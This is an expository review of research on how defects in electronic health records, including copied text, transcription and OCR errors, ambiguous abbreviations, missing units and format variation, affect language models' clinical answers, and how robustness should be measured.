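# How noisy, incomplete and multimodal clinical records affect language models

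## Clinical records and what robustness to their defects means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It responds to a prompt, which contains the instruction, the question and any other material that a user or software supplies. In medicine, that material may come from a patient's electronic health record (EHR), which holds the hospital's notes, test results, orders, prescriptions, billing codes and images for that patient. Hospitals already use language models to summarise charts and draft documents, and researchers test them on diagnosis and treatment questions. Most of those tests use short, tidy cases like those in medical examinations. Hospital records are longer and much less tidy, so an answer that is right for the tidy version of a case may be wrong or unsupported given the hospital's record of the same case.

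### What a model receives

A model rarely gets the whole record, so a fact in the record can be missing from the prompt. Records are long, and the model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Those in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) ran from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a team at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo let OpenAI's GPT-4.1 use software tools to fetch items from a live hospital database, and still found that long, repetitive data risked overflowing the window.

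Much of the text consists of progress notes, in which a clinician describes how a patient is doing on one day or at one visit and sets out the plan. Clinicians type little of it. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia explain in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) that American record systems mostly require a new document for each encounter and a separate one from each author, so the easiest way to keep an old fact in view is to paste it into the new note. In their 104 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system, half of all words repeated earlier text about the same patient. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, traced the origin of each character in the notes of one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022. In notes by residents (doctors in training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from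 templates, and 16% was typed or dictated. A template, according to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, inserts either generic wording, for example for a physical examination, or a list from the record, such as current medications. A pasted plan may be out of date, and generic wording may describe an examination that nobody carried out.

Speech-recognition software produces the first draft of a dictated note. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from 2016 through each stage of editing. They counted 7.4 errors per 100 words in the software's output, 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist edited it, and 0.3 in the version the physician signed. The software is old, but the result still matters because people removed most of the errors,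 and newer workflows involve fewer people. An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had editing data for 960 such drafts from the summer of 2024. Physicians left 14.9% of them unchanged, though some of those may have needed no edits.

A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay into diagnoses, test results, treatment and follow-up. Its author usually compiles it by hand from the patient's record, and the summary omits whatever the author overlooks. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* estimates that about 80% of the record is free text. Language models now write some of these summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians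 at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025 without knowing whether a model or a physician had written each one. They rated the model's summaries similar to the physicians' for correctness but lower for completeness.

Laboratory results can reach a model with errors or gaps, even though an analyser can usually send them to the record without anyone retyping them. Each result is a row in a table, and the number means little without its unit, reference range, time and specimen, any of which can be lost when software flattens the table into text for a prompt. Reports from outside laboratories may arrive on paper or by fax, and staff then file them as scanned pages. A text-only model can use these pages only after optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into machine-readable characters. A smudge or a skewed column can cause OCR to attach a value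 to the wrong test.

X-rays and other scans enter the record with a radiologist's written report. To use the image itself, a hospital needs a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. Noise, blur, cropping and patient movement all degrade images, as do faults specific to each machine. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 40 kinds of defect across eight types of imaging.

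### MIMIC, the usual source of test records

Privacy rules keep most hospital records away from researchers, so much of this work relies on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version covers about 365,000 patients admitted to the hospital's emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. Its curators deliberately left the data uncleaned and warn that it may contain implausible values (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Researchers can link these records to 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports (PhysioNet), and to 377,110 chest X-ray images (Brown University's *MIMIC-IV* guide).

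MIMIC's omissions limit what tests on it can show. Its documentation lists discharge summaries and radiology reports as the only notes in the current release, so experiments on those notes cannot reveal much about the daily progress notes, where copying is heaviest. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) that, to de-identify the notes, software replaced names and other identifiers with three underscores, and the team removed the social history and discharge instructions from every summary. The database also keeps only the final result of each bacterial culture, although the treating doctors saw interim ones. A model that works from MIMIC may therefore see results that the doctors did not yet have and miss other information that was available to them.

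### Five kinds of defect

Corrupted text differs in its characters or words from what the author meant to write or say. Ambiguous or variable expression includes shorthand with more than one reading and different ways of writing the same fact. Information is missing when a value or document is absent, whether nobody measured it, nobody recorded it or nobody supplied it to the model. False or redundant content includes statements that are untrue, out of date or repeated. The last kind concerns modalities, which are forms of data such as free text, laboratory values and images. One modality may be absent, or two may contradict each other.

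These kinds of defect overlap, since a corrupted digit is also a false statement. The kind of defect also doesn't determine how much it matters. In the table below, the transcription errors come from Zhou and colleagues and the heparin instruction comes from Grattan and colleagues. The other entries are invented examples.

| Kind of defect | Clinical meaning intact | Evidence lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
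| Corrupted text | "cereal" for "serial" | "70-year-old" for "17-year-old" |
| Ambiguous or variable expression | "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" | "MS" with nothing to show whether it means multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis |
| Missing information | No shoe size in a question about antibiotics | No allergy list in a question about antibiotics |
| False or redundant content | An accurate paragraph that appears twice | "Continue heparin" after the team has stopped it |
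| Absent or conflicting modalities | No X-ray image, but a full report of the finding in question | An image of a left-sided fracture with a report of a right-sided one |

### Two requirements

Definitions of robustness tend to focus on the middle column. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to maintain performance despite perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input, or despite shifts in the data or its context. A model should give the same answer when a defect leaves the record's meaning intact. But when a defect removes or alters evidence, the answer should often change, and a model that keeps its original answer in those cases has failed.

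A patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise blood potassium. The doctor asks whether to add spironolactone, which can raise it further. The latest potassium result is 5.6 mmol/L, above the usual upper limit of about 5.0, so the right answer is no. A typing slip that turns "potassium" into "potasium" doesn't change that answer. If the potassium result is missing, the record supports neither a yes nor a no, and the right answer is that somebody must check the potassium first.

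If both defective versions are marked against the original answer, "no", a model that always replies "no" shows no drop in accuracy, although it was guessing when the potassium result was missing. A model that asks for the missing result loses a mark for doing what a careful doctor would do. Comparing the models by a single accuracy drop therefore ranks the guessing model higher. The remedy is to give the version without potassium its own correct answer and to report the two kinds of test separately.

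A wrong digit is harder to assess. Suppose the record gives a potassium result of 3.6 when the laboratory measured 5.6. If the model sees no other potassium result and finds no potassium-related reason to object to the new drug, it has read the record correctly. The lost accuracy then measures the harm from the defect. It counts against the model only if something else in the prompt, such as a result of 5.5 from the day before, should have raised a doubt.

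### Measuring the effect

To show that a defect in a record changed a model's answer, an experimenter needs a clean and degraded pair, meaning two versions of one case that differ only in that defect. Comparisons without such pairs are hard to interpret. In the Finnish study, the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly answered 61.3% of questions about the shortest quarter of records and 40.6% of questions about the longest quarter. The investigators caution that the patients and questions also differed, so record length may not explain the whole gap.

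The absolute drop is accuracy on the clean versions minus accuracy on the degraded ones, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by the clean accuracy. The Finnish figures, used here only to illustrate the arithmetic, give an absolute drop of 20.7 points and a relative drop of 34%. The two measures can give quite different impressions. Cui and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose Google model since replaced by newer versions, dropped 54% on questions about degraded medical images, while specialised medical models dropped less than 20%. If those are relative drops, a model that started at 80% and dropped 54% would finish near 37%. A model that started at 40% and dropped 20% would finish lower, at 32%, despite its smaller drop.

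Both measures can also miss changes altogether. Suppose a model answers 100 cases, first clean and then with typing errors that leave the meaning intact:

| | Right when degraded | Wrong when degraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both with and without the typing errors, so the absolute and relative drops are zero. Yet ten patients who had a right answer now have a wrong one, and ten who had a wrong answer now have a right one. The drop is the difference between these two groups, whereas the share of answers that change includes both. That share may exceed 20%, because a wrong answer can also change to a different wrong answer. Some of the changes may not be due to the typing errors, since many models' answers vary even when the prompt is identical.

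The choice of cases can also hide switches. For one of its tests, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. In the example of 100 cases above, this design would keep 80. The model would still answer 70 of them correctly, so measured accuracy would fall from 100% to 87.5%. The ten cases that improved would be left out. This is a reasonable way to look for fragile knowledge, but it cannot estimate the net effect of a defect on a whole set of patients.

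The share of answers that change should be close to zero when the defect is harmless misspellings and high when decisive evidence is missing. In the second case, the experimenter must also check what the new answers are, because replacing one guess with another is no improvement.

### Writing the requirements down for each task

No general-purpose test can settle whether a model is robust if the right response depends on the defect and the question. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. They looked at more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models. They consider this a weak guarantee because the relationships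 between the datasets are generally unknown. Only 9.8% of the models were tested on data from an external site.

They propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that need testing. Each entry is based on the mechanism that degrades the input and the measure of performance that needs protection from it. One of their two examples is a pharmacy chatbot for over-the-counter medicines. Its list includes typing errors and paraphrases, adverse drug interactions, non-existent drugs and partly missing patient information, and the chatbot may refuse the task if the patient will not supply enough information. The other example, an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans, must cope with common imaging artefacts but may refuse when image quality is too low. The specifications therefore cover both requirements of robustness, the second by stating when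 the model may decline.

The proposal is partly a reaction to tests that define a defect by its size. Edit distance, a common measure for text, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Serial" is two edits from "cereal", and "17" is two edits from "70". A test that permits any two edits treats these errors as equivalent, although the first is a harmless misspelling and the second changes a patient's age from 17 to 70. Xian and colleagues would give priority to realistic typing errors and distracting medical details over random changes to characters.

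The measure of success also depends on the task. In their supplement, Xian and colleagues recommend worst-case figures for high-risk uses, where an average can hide a few dangerous failures. For diagnostic support, they suggest measuring accuracy in the patient group for which the model performs worst. For summaries of clinical text, they would test how typing errors, grammatical mistakes, narrative style and differences in documentation between institutions affect the output, including its factual faithfulness.

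A specification for the potassium question might allow misspellings to change one answer in 100, and require the model to ask for the potassium result in 95 of every 100 cases that lack it. These thresholds are invented, and the two published examples list scenarios without pass marks. The commentary cites no trial in which products with a specification did less harm than products without one. Someone must also decide which defects are realistic enough to include. Only 11 of the 33 robustness studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed used scenarios that could plausibly arise in clinical work.

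## Typing, speech-recognition and scanning errors in text

Corrupted text is one of the easier defects to study because a short program can add errors to thousands of clean notes and keep the originals for comparison. Results vary widely, and much of the difference comes from what the model has to do with the text. In some tests, accuracy hardly changed at corruption rates of 5–15%, while in another, errors in one of every 40 characters lowered the score by nearly a third.

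### How experimenters make the errors

Programs imitate typing errors by editing single characters. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025) lists the four usual edits: inserting a letter ("fewver" for "fever"), deleting one ("fver"), swapping two ("fevre") and replacing one, for example with its neighbour on the keyboard ("fecer"). Real typing errors are less random, so *perturber* (2026), a software service for making test data, also offers common misspellings, doubled keys and missed spaces. A misspelling can affect a language model because a common word is often a single token, while its misspelling is split into fragments that seldom appeared together in the training text.

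Experimenters usually imitate speech-recognition errors by swapping a word for one that sounds the same. For example, "ileum", part of the small intestine, becomes "ilium", part of the hip bone, which a spell-checker will not flag. Real speech software seldom makes this mistake. Of the 8,161 errors that Zhou and colleagues counted in raw dictation, only 28 were sound-alike words, while 35% were missing words and 27% were added ones. Error rates also depend heavily on the setting. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, cites word error rates of 7.4% in general dictation, 71% in emergency department notes and up to 98% in nursing documentation.

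To simulate scanning errors, the program swaps characters of similar shape, such as 0 and O, 1 and l, or "rn" and "m", and may turn "history" into "h1story". It scatters these swaps through the text, but real errors probably cluster on poor-quality pages, since *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) links the errors of several OCR programs to blur, rotation and print showing through from the back of the sheet. Some vision-language models avoid the OCR step by reading the page image directly.

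Other programs delete whole words, which is more likely to remove evidence. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, asked ten people with medical training whether altered sentences still meant the same thing. By majority vote, 87% of sentences kept their meaning after character edits or mild word changes, such as a wrong verb tense, but only 30% did after word deletion, negation, reordering or replacement with a supposed synonym. A model may therefore be right to change its answer when a word is deleted.

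### Predicting the next diagnosis

In *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, Koo (2025) tested two models on predicting the diagnoses that 8,000 patients from MIMIC-IV would have at their next hospital visit. The models used each patient's earlier discharge summaries and chose from 46 broad categories, such as "heart diseases". Koo scored the models by Recall@10, the share of a patient's actual diagnoses (about nine on average) that appeared among the model's top ten.

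Koo then damaged the notes in four ways, one at a time: removing laboratory values (at a rate of 20–30%), duplicating earlier notes (30–40%), swapping sound-alike words (5–15%) and confusing characters as OCR does (5–15%).

| Notes | Recall@10, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Recall@10, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4787 | 0.3629 |
| Laboratory values removed | 0.4781 | 0.3630 |
| Earlier note duplicated | 0.4799 | 0.3608 |
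| Characters confused | 0.4808 | 0.3623 |
| Sound-alike words swapped | 0.4804 | 0.3636 |

No corruption changed either score by more than 0.21 percentage points, and scores rose in five of the eight comparisons. Newer models have replaced both models tested, and the averages may hide gains and losses that cancel out.

Koo's ablation, which removed one part of the method at a time, suggests why the scores were so steady. It used GPT-4o-mini and the text with confused characters. The method had three parts: the broad categories, a prompt telling the model to reason from organ systems down to specific categories, and the patient's demographic details.

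| Version | Clean | Characters confused | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.3629 | 0.3623 | 0.0006 |
| Without the reasoning prompt | 0.3580 | 0.3571 | 0.0009 |
| Without demographic details | 0.3425 | 0.3473 | −0.0048 |
| Without the broad categories | 0.1085 | 0.0957 | 0.0128 |

Koo credits all three parts of the method with making it robust. But the reasoning prompt added about half a point on both clean and damaged notes, so it made the model slightly more accurate but not noticeably more tolerant of noise. The broad categories did improve tolerance. Without them, confused characters lowered the score by 12% relative to clean notes, compared with 0.2% with them. The categories reduced the loss by making the question easier, because "heart diseases" is correct whether the patient returns with a heart attack or a faulty valve.

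### Whether minority patients fare less stably

Koo also concludes that corruption makes predictions less stable for racial minorities, and that group size does not explain this. The evidence is that their scores fluctuate more and have wider 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values compatible with the data). But small groups have wide intervals even when the notes contain no errors. Interval width generally shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a group with a quarter of the patients has an interval about twice as wide.

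The table uses that rule to check Koo's figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It gives each interval's width as a percentage of the group's Recall@10. The "expected" column shows the White group's width adjusted only for the number of patients.

| Group | Patients | Expected width | Width, clean notes | Width, damaged notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,742 | – | 2.1% | 2.0–2.1% |
| Black | 1,153 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.4–4.8% |
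| Hispanic/Latino | 381 | 8.0% | 8.5% | 7.9–8.5% |
| Other | 263 | 9.6% | 10.1% | 10.2–10.6% |
| Asian | 240 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0–10.7% |
| Unknown | 221 | 10.4% | 11.1% | 10.8–11.9% |

Group size explains nearly all of the difference in interval width, and damaging the notes barely widens the intervals. The scores also change little. The largest change was a rise of 1.1 points for Asian patients, whose interval spans about 5 points. Patients aged 18 to 40 have intervals about a fifth wider than their number predicts, but this is true even on clean notes.

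These figures don't show that corruption affects every group equally. A better test would measure how each patient's results change from clean to damaged notes and compare those changes between groups. Corruption may also lower scores for rare diseases. For blood and endocrine cancers in the youngest age group, confused characters cut GPT-4o-mini's score for finding cases while avoiding false alarms from 0.36 to 0.20. But the same corruption raised the score for another group of cancers from 0.13 to 0.18, and a handful of patients can greatly change the scores for rare diseases.

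### What "stable" means

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical text classifier. They report that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 conditions, or 56%. The 270 are not separate experiments. They come from 72 combinations of model, task, type of error and amount of error, each scored on three or four overlapping measures. Counting each combination once gives the same 56% and shows that removing words did the most harm:

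| Type of error | Improved | Stable | Worse | Lost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

"Stable" here means a loss of less than 5% of the original score. A model that fell from 80% to 77% correct would count as stable, although it would give a wrong answer for 30 more patients in every 1,000.

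The error rates were extreme. The mildest typing condition altered 10% of characters and the harshest altered 50%, whereas the signed notes in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 0.3 errors per 100 words. One of the three tasks was classifying emotion in tweets, which has little to do with clinical records. Excluding that task raises the share of stable or improved results to 67% and leaves only three of the 15 most severe failures.

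Some of the improvements were artefacts of how answers were marked. One medical abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and the dataset's answer was "digestive system disease". The model chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which is medically reasonable but counted as wrong. When the program garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model lost evidence for "neoplasm" and switched to the expected answer, which raised its score.

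### Extracting exact values

Noise did far more damage in a test that required exact copying. In *Key Coverage Matters*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small extractor to find the value for each named field in scanned Chinese cancer reports. The extractor is based on BERT, an early language model that labels text rather than writing it. They then corrupted the text of 1,242 reports by substituting, deleting and inserting characters. They measured exact-match F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are exactly right with the share of the reports' values that the extractor found.

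| Characters in error | Exact-match F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.906 |
| 2.5% | 0.632 |
| 5% | 0.481 |
| 10% | 0.303 |
| 20% | 0.140 |

If each character has a 97.5% chance of surviving, a 14-character value has about a 70% chance of surviving intact (0.975^14), so a steep fall in F1 is expected. The F1 at 2.5% error is also 70% of the clean figure. An extractor that copies text from the page cannot return a string that is no longer there. If the answer key kept the original values, even a perfect copy of the damaged text would be marked wrong, and the test would mostly measure damage to the text.

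Wang and colleagues call this a stress test and do not present it as an estimate of real OCR error. They ran it only on the small extractor. A large language model might correct a misspelled drug name that an extractor can only copy, but it could not reliably correct a corrupted number.

### Older and smaller models

Tests of earlier models have shaped the view that clinical language models are fragile. Moradi and colleagues tested ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo, three models trained partly on hospital notes, on four tasks. Up to one character-level edit per sample lowered scores by 4 to 9 points on average, and up to four edits lowered them by 9 to 13. In one case, ClinicalBERT recognised that a sentence reporting no remaining symptoms contradicted one reporting severe abdominal pain, but it failed to do so when "symptoms" was misspelled as "symtpoms" and "severe" as "seveer".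 Many of the samples were only a sentence or two long, so a single edit could damage a word the answer depended on. Character errors lowered scores the least on all four tasks for ClinicalELMo, which builds its representation of a word from the word's characters.

Typing errors affect larger models less. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typing errors in 20% of characters changed 16% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) and 6% of decisions by one with 9 billion.

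*From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (Mama, Sheri and colleagues, 2025) presents the Noisy Diagnostic Benchmark, which covers a different kind of noise, the hesitation and digression in patients' statements. A language model wrote 3,600 sets of three statements, each set based on one list of symptoms. The first statement in each set is concise, and the next two ramble progressively more. Mama and colleagues trained three small models on only the concise statements. BERT's diagnostic accuracy fell from 98.3% on concise statements to 79.2% on the most rambling ones, and the accuracy of Flan-T5, which generates text, fell from 97.1% to 87.1%. ClinicalBERT scored 97.9% on concise statements, 83.8% on moderately rambling ones and 86.2% on the most rambling.

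These drops are weak evidence about the effect of spelling errors, and rambling may not be their only cause. In the published example, a patient with psoriasis mentions sensitive skin and dented nails. The longest version adds digressions about hives, pollen and a new cat, which all suggest an allergy and so change the evidence as well as the style.

### Why tolerance depends on the task

A discharge summary may mention heart failure in the diagnosis list, the account of the hospital stay and the reason for a diuretic, and copied text adds more repeats. If an error garbles one mention, a model can still identify the broad diagnostic category from another. The dose of the diuretic may appear only once, and a question about it requires the exact value, so an error there can lead to a wrong answer.

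In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, typing errors in 20% of characters changed no more than 3% of a 0.8-billion-parameter model's decisions on triage cases, which involve judging how urgently a patient needs care. The same errors changed 28% of the same model's decisions on HANS, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. Fewer triage decisions changed because the cases contained several clues to the right answer, and enough of those clues survived the errors.

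Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, found a similar split within a single system. They added office, cafeteria and traffic noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed each recording, and the language model Qwen3-235B turned the transcript into a structured note with a triage level. The mildest noise raised the word error rate from 16.5% to 17.3%, and 93% of triage levels stayed the same. Yet the share of notes rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. GPT-5.2 made these ratings by comparing each note with a list of facts that physicians had checked. Errors across the tests included "flights of stairs" becoming "steps", which made a fairly fit patient seem severely breathless, and pain lasting "two hours" becoming pain lasting "two days".

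Language models can use context to correct some speech-recognition errors but not others. In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) read 100 surgical case reports aloud to eight current transcription systems. Depending on the system, 30% to 68% of transcripts contained at least one clinically significant error. The lowest rate came from passing one system's transcripts through GPT-5 for correction, which cut the share from 53% to 30%. GPT-5 changed the non-existent drug "flucocytosine" to "flucloxacillin", which suited the infection described. But it often left wrong numbers uncorrected, including a "6%" that should have been "60%". It also introduced four new errors, one of which changed "malformation" to "malignant".

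### One wrong digit

Suppose a hospital scans the medication lists of 100 patients, each with ten doses. OCR misreads one character, changing one patient's daily dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from 1 mg to 7 mg. A language model that extracts all 1,000 doses exactly as they appear in the OCR text is still 99.9% accurate against the paper lists. If another model predicts the patients' next diagnoses from the same text, its score may not change, because the text still says that the patient takes warfarin and has an irregular heartbeat.

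Some patients take 1 mg and others take 7 mg, so neither number looks wrong on its own. But a patient who needs 1 mg and receives 7 mg could bleed dangerously. Average accuracy alone would give this error the same weight as a wrong vitamin dose.

Scores based on the similarity of two texts have the same weakness. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated the clinical impact of 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech. Word error rate and the other standard scores did poorly at separating the harmless errors from the serious ones. For example, changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" alters one word but reverses the meaning.

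It is more informative to score doses, units and negations separately and to count the records with at least one serious error. The raw dictations studied by Zhou and colleagues had only 0.4 clinically significant errors per 100 words, but 64% of the notes had at least one. After editing and signature, 8% still did. In one signed note, the doctor had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

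## Ambiguous shorthand and different ways of writing the same fact

A record can be hard to interpret even when every character in it is correct. Some expressions, such as "MS", are ambiguous because they have several meanings, which leaves part of the evidence in doubt. The rest of the record often makes the intended meaning clear, but when it doesn't, the model has to ask somebody or keep the possible meanings open. Clinicians also write the same fact in different ways, such as "BP 120/80" and "blood pressure of 120 over 80". This variation doesn't change the evidence, so a model's answer shouldn't depend on which expression the clinician chose.

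### Abbreviations

The abbreviation "PA" has 128 possible meanings, according to the medical news site MDedge. Most abbreviations have far fewer. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* uses an English dictionary that lists 5,794 expansions for 3,758 medical abbreviations, or about 1.5 each. Much clinical shorthand has only one meaning but is unfamiliar to anyone who hasn't worked in a hospital.

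Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested language models on ambiguous and unfamiliar shorthand. For ambiguous shorthand, they used CASI, a collection of snippets from real notes, each containing an abbreviation with at least two possible expansions. For unfamiliar shorthand, they wrote MedLingo, 100 questions about terms from MIMIC-IV discharge notes, with as little context as possible. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, correctly expanded 76% of the CASI abbreviations and 83% of the MedLingo terms. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64% on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from October 2024, scored 96% on MedLingo. The researchers didn't test it on CASI, which may have been in its training data.

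Models did better on terms that were common in their training text, so rarity probably explains many of the errors. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte training collection, use it in that sense. "GBM" (glioblastoma, a brain tumour) occurs only 1,824 times in the notes but in about 204,000 Dolma documents.

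High scores on ambiguous abbreviations can be misleading. Some CASI snippets contain the answer, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later an "EC fistula". In multiple-choice versions of the task, a model can also score well by always picking the most common expansion, but it will then be wrong for patients who have the rarer condition. Average scores also hide differences between abbreviations. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, which tested older classifiers, the best F1 score was 0.99 for "MG" but only 0.65 for "PR".

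One possible remedy is to have a model spell out every abbreviation before anyone uses the note. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GPT-4 on 1,618 physicians' notes, and a detailed review of 20 found no lost content. The paper also acknowledges that a model cannot settle an abbreviation when the context is unclear. Expansion makes matters worse in those cases, because a doctor who sees "multiple sclerosis" instead of "MS" has no reason to check which disease the note's author meant.

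### Hedged diagnoses and missing units

"Cannot exclude pneumonia" in an X-ray report may express real suspicion or only habitual caution. "Rule out pneumonia" is a plan to test for the disease, so a model that adds pneumonia to the patient's diagnoses has misread it. AI-written notes may omit hedges, which changes what the record supports and can also change how a model weighs an opinion. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when prompts stated outside opinions assertively, and advises users to hedge.

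A number without its unit can be ambiguous in the same way. Laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) in some countries and in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in others, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. A note might record only "glucose 5.6". In mmol/L, that is about 101 mg/dL, which is ordinary after a meal. If the patient was fasting, it is just inside the American prediabetes range, which *LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis* (2025) starts at 100 mg/dL. In mg/dL, 5.6 is about 0.3 mmol/L, which is life-threateningly low. If the note also describes the patient chatting about the weekend, only mmol/L makes sense, so a model can safely choose that reading.

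A glucose of 25 with no unit is a harder case because living patients can have either 25 mg/dL or 25 mmol/L, and both are dangerous. A patient at 25 mg/dL has severely low glucose and needs sugar at once. 25 mmol/L equals 450 mg/dL, and sugar would raise it further. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (2025) asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None of the models asked for the unit, and they disagreed about whether the level was too high or too low.

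When a record states the unit, the value is no longer ambiguous, but a model can still use it wrongly. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which examines medical calculations, gives the example of a creatinine of 134 µmol/L put straight into a formula that expects mg/dL. The correct input is about 1.5, so the resulting estimate of kidney function is meaningless. *PRIME-CVD* (2026), an artificial dataset for teaching, imitates the way both names and units vary in real records. It labels one long-term measure of blood sugar "HbA1c", "A1C" or "Glycated hemoglobin" and converts 5% of its values from per cent to mmol/mol. After conversion, a result of 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, appears as 47.5.

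### The same vital signs in three formats

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, measured the effect of variation on its own. Their test, ClinicNumRobBench, takes 200 MIMIC-IV patients with between one and 50 sets of vital signs each, recorded in the emergency department. A program writes out each patient's readings in three ways:

- as structured fields, each with a name and a value;
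- as fixed sentences, with the same wording for every reading;
- in a realistic note style, with wording borrowed from other patient descriptions.

The note style uses passages from a public collection of 180,000 patient descriptions, chosen because they contain many numbers. GPT-4.1-mini marked the vital signs in each passage, and the program replaced those numbers with the MIMIC-IV patient's own. The collection includes examination questions and published case reports, so the style is more varied than the fixed sentences but often tidier than a hospital note.

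The questions come from 42 templates and cover four operations: retrieval (looking up one value at a given time), arithmetic (doing a calculation), comparison (finding when a vital sign was highest or first crossed a threshold), and aggregation (counting the readings that meet a condition). The program computes the right answers, and a model's answers must match them exactly. The paper reports 1,624 questions in total, but its counts for the four operations add up to 1,424.

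One arithmetic template requires calculating mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. It equals the lower (diastolic) reading plus a third of the difference between the upper (systolic) and lower readings. For 120/80, that is 80 + 40/3 = 93.3 mmHg. A model that swapped the two readings would compute 120 − 40/3 = 106.7 mmHg. An aggregation template requires counting the readings with a mean pressure above 100, so the same mistake would add this normal reading to the count.

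The table gives the median accuracy of the 17 models and the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest overall, both in per cent. The 17 include Qwen3-8B twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.

| Operation | Median, fields | Median, sentences | Median, notes | GPT-4.1-mini, fields | GPT-4.1-mini, sentences | GPT-4.1-mini, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98.3 | 98.3 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 |
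| Arithmetic | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Comparison | 63.5 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
| Aggregation | 50.3 | 51.7 | 38.4 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

Turning fields into fixed sentences made almost no difference. The note style lowered accuracy on every operation, most of all on comparison and aggregation, where a model has to get many readings right to answer one question. In the note style, the newer and larger GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini on retrieval and arithmetic but worse on comparison (72.2%) and aggregation (62.2%). GPT-4.1-mini had an advantage in that format because it had picked out the vital signs in the source passages, but this can't fully explain the gap, since it also beat GPT-5 on comparison and aggregation with structured fields. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

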